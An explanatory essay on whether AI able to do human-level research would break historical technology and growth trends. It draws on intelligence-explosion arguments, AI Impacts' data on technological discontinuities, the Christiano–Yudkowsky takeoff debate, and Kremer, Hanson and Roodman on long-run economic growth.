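# Would AI that can do human-level research be a break in history, and what would that mean for forecasting?

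## What kind of AI the argument is about, and where the argument came from

Human-level research AI is AI that can do all the work people now do to advance science and technology. Since the 1960s, a series of writers have argued that such AI, or something close to it, would break with the entire earlier course of technology. The question is whether progress would continue at roughly its familiar pace once machines could advance it without people, or depart from that pace altogether. This matters for forecasting because many long-range forecasts extend past trends, which are poor guides once their causes have changed.

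In outline the argument runs as follows:

1. Research drives technological change.
2. The number of human minds has limited research.
3. Human-level research AI would lift that limit, because its owners could copy it at will, run the copies at high speed and set them to improving their own design.
4. Progress would therefore leave its past path.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out a related argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see what they would have to deny. The same approach works for the argument here. An opponent might deny premise 2, arguing that instruments, money and the time experiments take have held research back as much as any shortage of minds. Or they might accept premises 1 to 3 but reject the conclusion, because they think something else would limit research as soon as minds became plentiful.

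### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to PASTA

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about machine intelligence, lists Alan Turing among the forerunners. Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and later called it an "intelligence explosion".

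Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. In his abstract he added that human survival depended on building one early. He declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would design them.

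To get from one better machine to a long series, we must also assume that each machine actually does what it is capable of doing, as Chalmers makes explicit. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not. Even if machines took over their own design entirely, progress could still slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if one step in the process does not speed up.

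Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence to come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range that has four years left. He also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which ended without one, and repeated the writer Charles Platt's complaint that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

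Vinge expected a break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would bring a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded", which is a very pessimistic view of forecasting. He also doubted that speed alone was enough. He called a human-like mind running very fast only "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Without minds better than human ones, he expected only a glut of technical riches.

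Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a version of the argument that does not require superhuman minds. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, meaning AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky argued that innovation still depends partly on human work, even with computers, and the human population grows only so fast. PASTA systems could make copies of themselves, some of them temporary, and run them at different speeds. The copies would have ideas, including ideas for making more and better PASTA systems, which would then have further ideas. He had earlier made the same point with an imaginary machine for copying people, the Duplicator. PASTA might also redesign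 its own mind and set off Good's explosion, but Karnofsky thought that systems merely as good as people at making more such systems could be enough for explosive progress. He held that PASTA was more likely than not to arrive this century.

This argument is closer to a suggestion by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, than to Good's. In 1985 Solomonoff discussed the effects of a fast-growing population of artificial AI researchers. Chalmers mentions this only in a footnote, as a "population explosion". This version is easier to accept in one respect, because someone who doubts that anything could be vastly cleverer than Einstein can still grant that a computer might one day match a competent chemist. It is harder to accept in another, because it depends on having a great many such researchers, and their discoveries may not grow in proportion to their number.

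### Training, running and rates of growth

Premise 3 depends on how developers make AI systems. The chess program Deep Blue followed detailed instructions written by programmers. Most recent progress has instead come from training, in which developers start with an artificial neural network, a set of adjustable connections in an empty or random state, and use a procedure that adjusts them by trial and error. Karnofsky's example is AlphaZero, which began with random moves and mastered chess by playing against itself. After each win, the procedure strengthened some connections and weakened others, so that the network came to associate positions like those in the game with victory for the side that had won. After a very large number of games, it could tell good positions from bad ones and choose its moves accordingly.

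Using the finished network is called running it, and this requires none of those practice games. The largest training runs can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But training produces a set of numbers, and whoever has them can run as many copies of the system as their computers can handle. Each human researcher, by contrast, takes decades to raise and educate. Compute is the computing power used to train systems, run them, and carry out experiments with them. Finding a capable system has so far taken far more compute than running it, so a developer who has just finished training one tends to own enough hardware to run many copies.

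The effect of a growing workforce depends on how it grows. A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount each year. One that grows exponentially gains the same percentage, so the yearly gain increases as the quantity does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an animal population, which adds new members in proportion to its size. Its growth follows $dA/dt = kA$, where $A$ is the size of the population and $k$ is the birth rate minus the death rate. A population of 100 that adds 10 members a year reaches 200 after ten years and 600 after fifty. If it instead grows by 10 percent a year, it reaches about 259 after ten years and more than 11,700 after fifty.

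Exponential growth can look dramatic without involving a break, because the percentage growth rate stays constant. That rate rises only if each doubling takes less time than the last. Chalmers quotes an extreme case that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and AI systems equal to humans take over that work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers points out that infinite speed is physically impossible. He calls this process a speed explosion to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. In principle, either could happen without the other.

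### What counts as human-level research AI

Human-level research AI is AI, as one system or many together, that can do all the work humans now do to advance science and technology, at comparable cost. The scope comes from PASTA, which Karnofsky also meant to cover either a single system or a collection. The definition adds a cost condition because a machine that matched a chemist but cost a million dollars an hour would not relieve a shortage of chemists.

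Cunningham and colleagues include cost in the definition of their own term, "R&D automatability". AI has reached it when it can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Karnofsky lists activities, but they measure results, so a system that made the same improvements through a quite different kind of work would meet their definition.

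"STEM-level AGI" is a looser notion (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, AGI for artificial general intelligence). Rob Bensinger introduced it in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), he defined it as AI with the basic mental machinery for reasoning about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. The definition describes a mind's capacity rather than its output, so a STEM-level AGI might be useless at physics because it had never studied any. Bensinger admitted that "basic mental machinery" was vague and offered a replacement test, which is whether an AI matches smart humans in one hard science, across all the scientific work that humans do in that field.

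Artificial general intelligence has many definitions. A common one, used in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, is a machine that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. Karnofsky chose PASTA partly to avoid disputes over this term, and he thought something narrower would be enough. Research AI need not write good novels or negotiate a divorce, and a team of specialised programs would work as well as one versatile machine. PASTA is more demanding in another way, since research includes manual work, which "cognitive task" may not cover.

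Superintelligence is much further off. Chalmers suggests defining it as AI that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, and he concedes that a critic might deny this. An argument about research work avoids this problem because it depends only on which jobs the machines can do and at what price.

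Bensinger thinks AI is very unlikely to stay at the human level for long. His MIRI essay gives the example of Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best players in the world within about a year. He adds that evolution never selected people for science, and that they can hold very little in mind at once. The comparison with Go is limited, because a Go program gets a clear verdict at the end of every game and can play millions of them, while biology, as Chan and colleagues note, may have to rely on slower and noisier feedback from the real world. A simpler reason to agree with Bensinger is that AI improves unevenly, and could be superhuman in areas such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. By the time AI can do the last piece of research work that still needs a person, it will probably be well past human level at many of the others.

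### Hard cases

A reader asked Bensinger whether "human-level" refers to one person's ability or to everyone's combined, and which person he had in mind. He suggested, without much confidence, the top 5 percent of Americans with doctorates in the sciences. He preferred to draw the line between top human scientists, who could build a superintelligence given enough time, and a million chimpanzees, who could not do so in billions of years without selective breeding. Human-level research AI must be able to do everything that human researchers do between them, so one artificial chemist, however good, falls short. The gap might close quickly if the same system could learn other subjects from textbooks, as Karnofsky expects some AIs to do. A collection of specialist systems could also meet the standard.

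The definition concerns ability, so a system that can do all the work counts even if it does hardly any of it. Cunningham and colleagues make the same choice, noting that people could keep working in research after AI became able to replace them, because new technology spreads slowly or because regulators stood in the way. Chalmers allows for this in his own argument with exceptions he calls defeaters, which are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A forecast of when human-level research AI will exist is therefore not a forecast of when progress will change, and the two dates could be years apart.

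An AI system might be able to do every part of research except physical experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "agentic scientific system" for something similar. Such a system plans and carries out research on a computer, from the first idea to the written report, and need not do anything in the physical world. King contrasts this with machines such as Adam, a robot he and his collaborators built to study yeast genes, which chose and performed its own experiments and revised its hypotheses based on the results. A system that cannot do physical experiments does not meet the definition of human-level research AI, and Bensinger also wanted STEM-level AGI to include running experiments and using physical tools. This limit would matter little in some fields, such as mathematics. Much of AI research consists of writing code and testing it on computers,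 so AI could take over the improvement of AI while people still did the laboratory work in biology. Chan and colleagues deal mainly with this narrower possibility. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress itself, with years of advances compressed into months or less, and they do not assume that progress in medicine or materials would also speed up.

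### How large a speed-up?

A critic of PASTA can fairly object that its definition doesn't specify how much AI would speed up science. AI that automated every research activity would meet the definition whether it made science 5 percent faster or a hundred times faster. Automation might also happen gradually. Machines now do nearly all the calculating in science and much of the drawing and measuring, so a scientist from 1900 might conclude that science was already mostly automated, yet this did not cause growth to explode. The share of the work that machines do could rise from 90 to 99 percent over many years while progress continued at a familiar pace.

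This is right as a point about the definition, and the condition about cost does not fix the definition, because replacing a human researcher with an artificial one that costs the same doesn't speed anything up. Karnofsky's case for an explosion rests on a further argument, that earlier machines always left some tasks to people, so the supply of people kept limiting the pace of growth however much else was automated. If that explains the steady growth so far, the last few percent of automation could matter more than all the rest, because only then could the research workforce grow as fast as anyone can build computers and improve the programs that run on them.

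## What would count as a discontinuity in history

Whether a faster research workforce would bring a break in history depends on what we mean by a break. A discontinuity, broadly, is a departure from what past trends would lead one to expect. People use the word for at least four different things:

- a jump, when a measured quantity suddenly moves far ahead of its trend
- a change of growth rate, when the quantity grows faster or slower for a long time afterwards
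- a new cause, when something that never operated before begins to drive events
- a forecasting failure, when methods that used to predict the quantity stop working

An event can be any one of these without being the others, so two people can agree on all the facts about an invention and still disagree about whether it was a discontinuity.

The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was a jump in ship size, but it was not a new kind of ship and did not start a period of faster growth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger one.

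Forecasters can sometimes predict a jump. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which cut the shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, and Grace points out that anyone who followed both could have predicted that the first rocket with that range would be far faster than any aircraft.

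When a savings account's interest rate goes from 2 to 4 percent, only its growth rate changes. The balance doesn't jump that day, it still grows through interest, and the owner can work out what it will be in ten years. Printing similarly sped up the growth of book production, although the press was also a new cause of growth. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by Grace's research group AI Impacts, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Production also jumped around the time the press appeared, but not by much more than it did in nearby centuries.

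A new cause can arrive without producing a sudden change in a trend. AI Impacts looked for penicillin's effect on syphilis in the United States and found no sudden change in cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have come into wide use. The earlier treatment seems to have worked nearly as well on patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant.

Forecasting can fail while the world carries on as before. If people stop answering their telephones, pollsters lose a good way of predicting elections, even if voters haven't changed. In physics, a theory about superconductors failed a year before the trend broke. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted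 at around that temperature. Grace thinks this was surprising mostly because of the theory, since the temperature wasn't far above the trend. The large jump came in 1987, when a related material superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Most of the systematic evidence is about jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from past progress. Its size is the number of extra years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

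AI Impacts illustrates the definition with computer chess. In 2007 the best program's rating jumped by slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. The group's later analysis found no chess jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Grace wrote that the trend was so smooth that a point in 2008 only four years ahead of it stood out.

In 2018 the group had verified about five jumps of more than about ten years of progress, and judged that such jumps were rare. It counted only measures that people would naturally want to improve. The number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, for example, might shoot up if one rich person took an interest, but this would be little evidence about technology. The group also excluded measures going from zero to one. The first Xootr scooter took the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which on this definition represents infinitely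 many years of progress. Every measure that starts at zero has such a jump, so counting them would not show how often existing trends break.

By 2020 AI Impacts had studied 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen contained one equal to at least a century. Many of the trends were too short or noisy to give a clear expectation, but ten events were jumps of at least a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. That is a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

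The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its rate may be too high for technology in general. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so a rate that includes earlier centuries may be too low for the present. Nuño Sempere separately did a rougher survey of 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He counted 12 that plausibly had a big discontinuity at some point, and guessed that about 4 would remain after a more thorough investigation.

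The size of a jump also depends on the curve one fits to past data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of British warships fit a hyperbola better, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a particular date, in this case the late 1860s. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, but measured against it, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

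Jumps often coincide with changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Growth can also speed up sharply without a jump. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the annual increase in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records.

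### Reasons to expect an exception

A low base rate matters less if there is a special reason to expect a jump. AI Impacts considered eleven such reasons and found none convincing, though it called the question open. It thought, for instance, that the ease of copying AI could enlarge a jump but not start one, and that feedback loops seldom run fast and far enough to dominate.

One argument for expecting a discontinuity in AI progress comes from human evolution. Humans are closely related to other hominids, such as chimpanzees and our extinct ancestors, yet are vastly more successful in some ways. If a small change in the brain made so much difference, a small improvement in AI might too. AI Impacts replies that evolution did not select for the things humans are unusually good at, such as engineering. It selected for short-term success in surviving and getting on with others, and it is unclear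 that humans were so much better at this than earlier hominids. If engineering ability had been selected for all along, an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have been a mediocre engineer, and the step from there to humans would have looked modest. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success more to language and other ways of sharing discoveries than to individual intelligence. These replies weaken the argument from evolution, but they don't show that AI will improve smoothly, since the engineering example is hypothetical.

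Progress might also jump if intelligence depends on a single key algorithm. If a technology is both simple and valuable, inventors may find most of it in one step and make enormous progress. Evolution seems to have found intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental moves a person needs to play Go might be enough for a large class of other intellectual work. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions needs a strong reason. Developers may also already have the algorithm in today's neural networks and need only more hardware and some adjustment. Progress would then normally be gradual, because hardware normally accumulates gradually.

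The argument that AI might "start high" depends on measures that AI Impacts had set aside. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that width from albatross-sized flying machines. The first AI with general abilities might likewise start at a high level on some measure that has never existed before. The reply is that if the new measure mattered, some broader and older measure would jump as well. An AI with a trait that could revolutionise the economy would also suddenly be much better at turning resources into profit, which people have been getting better at for a long time. Nuclear weapons fit this reply fairly well. They released thousands of times more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

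### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued for a sudden break, against the economist Robin Hanson. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes how Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over the gradual side with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. ("Takeoff" here means the rise of AI from modest abilities to abilities far beyond ours.) Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes 19 percent growth a year, so even the gradual view implies an economy growing about six times as fast. Christiano put the chance of a more sudden takeoff at about one in three.

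Christiano expects someone to build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. A worse version of a machine is usually easier to make, and if it would be nearly as useful, people will make it first. Change would still be fast, and the world would already look very strange by the time the most powerful systems arrived. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, explains that progress is usually gradual because most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows, and gunmakers improved them bit by bit over centuries. The essay finds two main exceptions. Sometimes so few people are working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did with flight. Sometimes a technology doesn't work at all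 until every necessary part is ready, as with the atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky thinks AI may well be like the bomb. He grants that weaker versions will come first, but doubts that they will have weaker versions of the same effects. An hour before physicists started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium was almost ready, and it did almost nothing. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, he and Nate Soares explain the physics. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. If we start with 1,000 neutrons and each produces 0.99 successors, practically none will be left after 1,000 generations, but if each produces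 1.01, there will be about 21 million. Adding a little uranium is enough to raise the number of successors from 0.99 to 1.01.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that our ancestors crossed some such threshold. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees but have much the same parts, and they grew by small steps. They say they don't know what the threshold was, or how close AI is to one. Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters that evolution did not select for engineering, because a modest change to an ape's brain still produced an animal that could learn nuclear physics. Designs with that property therefore exist, and AI developers might come across one too. He also doubts that weaker AI would transform the economy first, because regulation and slow adoption would hold it back. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval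 takes months.

AI Impacts argues that spending tends to smooth out thresholds of this sort. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, with only a small gain in value for money. But the record for crossing the Atlantic did jump because of a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster for years without affecting the record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed without stopping in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

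Christiano's argument is strongest where many firms compete and customers will pay for something half as good, as they already do with AI. Yudkowsky's is strongest for abilities that are worth little until they are nearly complete. Research probably involves both. A system that can do half of a chemist's work is useful, while one that can run a whole laboratory but ruins every tenth experiment may still need constant human supervision.

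The two disagree less than this may suggest. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, both sides largely accept that progress would be very fast once AI had reached the human level, and they differ over what happens before then. Even in the chain reaction, the number of neutrons doesn't jump. The explosion comes from a small change in growth rate. Just above the threshold, the number rises by 1 percent per generation, which causes an explosion only because the generations are extremely short.

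### A smooth curve that looks like a cliff

Suppose an economy has grown by 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year, for three centuries. Its growth then starts to speed up, with each month's growth rate 3 percent higher than the last, so that it grows by 0.25 percent in the first month and 0.2575 percent in the second. Nobody would notice the difference from one month to the next. But after five years output is up by half, compared with 16 percent on the old trend, and after ten years it has grown nearly sixteenfold, compared with a rise of 35 percent. By then the economy is growing by more than 8 percent a month, but that rate is still rising by only a quarter of a percentage point each month.

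On an ordinary scale, even steady growth eventually looks almost vertical, so a chart of the whole history should use a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same height. The old trend is then a straight line that rises by 13 doublings in 300 years. The last ten years add four more, and by the end the line is more than thirty times as steep as before.

AI Impacts' definition gives very different answers for this curve depending on how often output is measured. If we measure it every month and extend the latest growth rate, each month's growth puts the economy about one day ahead of that trend. If we measure it once a decade, we find 92 years of progress in ten, a discontinuity of 82 years. Historians often have only widely spaced figures, and AI Impacts' own series for early book production has gaps of fifty or a hundred years.

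The world economy raises the same problem. Its output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a single accelerating curve, yet on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution seems sudden. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

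### What the case for a historical break needs

The case for a break needs both a new cause and a change in growth rate. Human-level research AI would be a new cause because people could build researchers instead of only raising and educating them. A new cause is not enough by itself, as penicillin shows. Progress would also have to speed up and stay fast long enough to matter. The record height for a structure rose from 5 metres to 13 over seven thousand years, and then the Egyptians raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A burst of AI progress could end the same way, but if it had first produced a century's worth of medical advances, people would keep them.

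A historical break does not require a sudden jump in AI capability. Even if Christiano is right that every AI system will be only slightly better than the one before, research could still speed up month by month, as in the imaginary economy, until it was far above its old trend. AI Impacts accepts that AI improving itself would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but says it could look much like one if growth became fast enough soon enough. The rarity of jumps is therefore weak evidence against a historical break. To rule one out, a sceptic has to explain why the growth rate would stay roughly where it is.

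Jumps matter more for other questions, such as how much warning people would get. AI Impacts thinks one group would probably need a large discontinuity to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If competitors were always a few months behind with something nearly as good, gaining that advantage would be much harder.

A forecast that extended the present rate of discovery would be badly wrong if that rate rose tenfold. But a forecaster who counted the AI researchers and estimated how much each of them added might still do reasonably well. One can argue for a break in history without making Vinge's much stronger claim that all our models must be discarded.

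Whether faster growth counts as a discontinuity also depends on which trend we expected to continue. A growth regime is a long period in which output or technology grows at a roughly steady rate, or follows one consistent rule. If the rule has always been that growth speeds up, faster growth would be a break from recent decades but not from the longer record. Christiano takes roughly this view, and sees AI as another, faster step in an acceleration already under way.

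## Whether earlier accelerations make it one of a series

The longer record consists mostly of population estimates. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence. A society that learned to produce more food ended up with more people rather than richer ones, so the size of its population is a rough guide to its output. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected estimates going back a million years, from which we can work out how long the human population took to double:

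| Period | World population (millions) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 1 to 4 | about 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 to 170 | about 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 to 545 | about 950 years |
| 1600 to 1800 | 545 to 900 | about 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 to 1,625 | about 120 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 3,019 to 3,693 | about 34 years |

People in several regions took up farming in the millennia after 10,000 BC, and mechanised factories spread through Britain from the late 1700s. Population growth was already speeding up before factories could have had much effect. More recently, output has grown faster than population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, even though population growth had peaked in 1968.

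The early population figures are very poor. Kremer took most of his from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph. Estimates of output add more guesswork. J. Bradford DeLong (1998), in *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person, which are inferences for the years before 1820. One version assumes that income in Asia and Africa did not change between 1500 and 1820.

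Growth is certainly far faster now than before farming, because even large errors in the early numbers would leave the early growth rates tiny. It is much less certain whether growth sped up steadily in between or in a few steps. Most studies of this start from much the same figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation for the acceleration starts from the fact that using an idea doesn't use it up. A better plough takes the same work to invent whether a thousand or a million farmers copy it. He then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice as many people would then have twice as many ideas, and technology would improve at twice the percentage rate.

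Better technology produces more food, and population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. The gain in population is larger than the gain in technology. If land accounts for a third of the value of production, a 10 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 33 percent more people. The larger population then has ideas faster still. In symbols,

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = cp$$

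where $p$ is the number of people and $c$ is a constant that depends on how inventive each person is and how much land matters. The left-hand side is the growth rate of population. It rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion, and population becomes infinite at a particular date.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population data and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked within a decade at 2.1 percent a year, and Roodman notes that it had fallen by half by 2020.

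Kremer found that the curve fit most of the record. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. He also found a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. The larger regions could support more people, so they should have advanced faster. When Europeans renewed contact around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120.

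This is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model gets the order right but not all the quantities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36.

### How falling birth rates broke the link

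Kremer's fuller version of the model also explains why the acceleration stopped. People can have children only so fast, so once technology was improving too quickly for population to keep up, income per person began to rise. At low incomes, richer families have more surviving children, but at higher incomes they have fewer, partly because parents' time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Additional output then made people richer without increasing the population.

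The line that Kremer fitted to past data would give population growth of about 4 percent a year at eight billion people, but the actual rate is about 1 percent. Output has also fallen behind the old trend. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts found that the acceleration of output growth slowed greatly during the twentieth century and reversed over the last fifty years. Scott Alexander discusses this change in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*.

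Research AI could restore the link that falling birth rates broke. An economy that produced more could build more computers and run more artificial researchers on them, even if people had no more children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very well for human labour. In its version of the loop, capital produces output, which people invest in more capital.

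### Hanson's growth regimes

Robin Hanson divides much the same record into a series of distinct growth regimes, which he calls modes. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000) fits three of them to world output. Output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, it would double every 6.3 years once the change from farming was complete. Growth under farming was thus about 250 times as fast as under foraging, and growth under industry would be about 140 times as fast as under farming.

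Hanson explains the earlier accelerations by arguing that the economy always contains some activities that grow much faster than the whole. Nearly all of them slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else starts to grow at its pace. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. A forecaster who accepted this account could look for something small that was already growing as fast as the whole economy would in the next regime.

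If the next regime were faster by a factor similar to past ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A later version of the paper, quoted by Econlib (2004), gives a range of 7 to 16 days and a forecast that the change will come within about seventy years. In one case Hanson worked through, the new regime would first become noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

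The range looks precise because it comes from three ratios that happen to be similar. Two of them compare economic regimes, while the third compares the growth of the foraging economy with the earlier growth of animal brains. The predicted dates for the next regime are less consistent. The economy doubled about nine times under foraging and seven or eight times under farming. It has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by this count the next regime should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got dates from 2067 to 2120 by counting in other ways.

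Hanson also tested his method by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. A simpler version, which adds up four exponential curves, predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. Fitted to the full record, that version puts the halfway point of the change to industry in 2020 and implies growth of between 5 and 6 percent a year around then, well above the average of about 3.7 percent a year that Roodman's figures give for 2000 to 2019.

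In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor. He expects that within a century or so the economy will start doubling every month or faster, and he thinks this transition would take less than five years.

### Roodman's single curve

Roodman fits one accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. To show why growth might accelerate, he imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology that produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units of each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stood still, output would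 have only doubled each generation.

In Roodman's fit, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. The model also includes random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward into later growth. These shocks greatly change when growth explodes. When he ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, one simulated economy exploded by 3000 BC, and others still had not by AD 5000.

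When the projection starts from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier estimated 2052, give or take ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2000).

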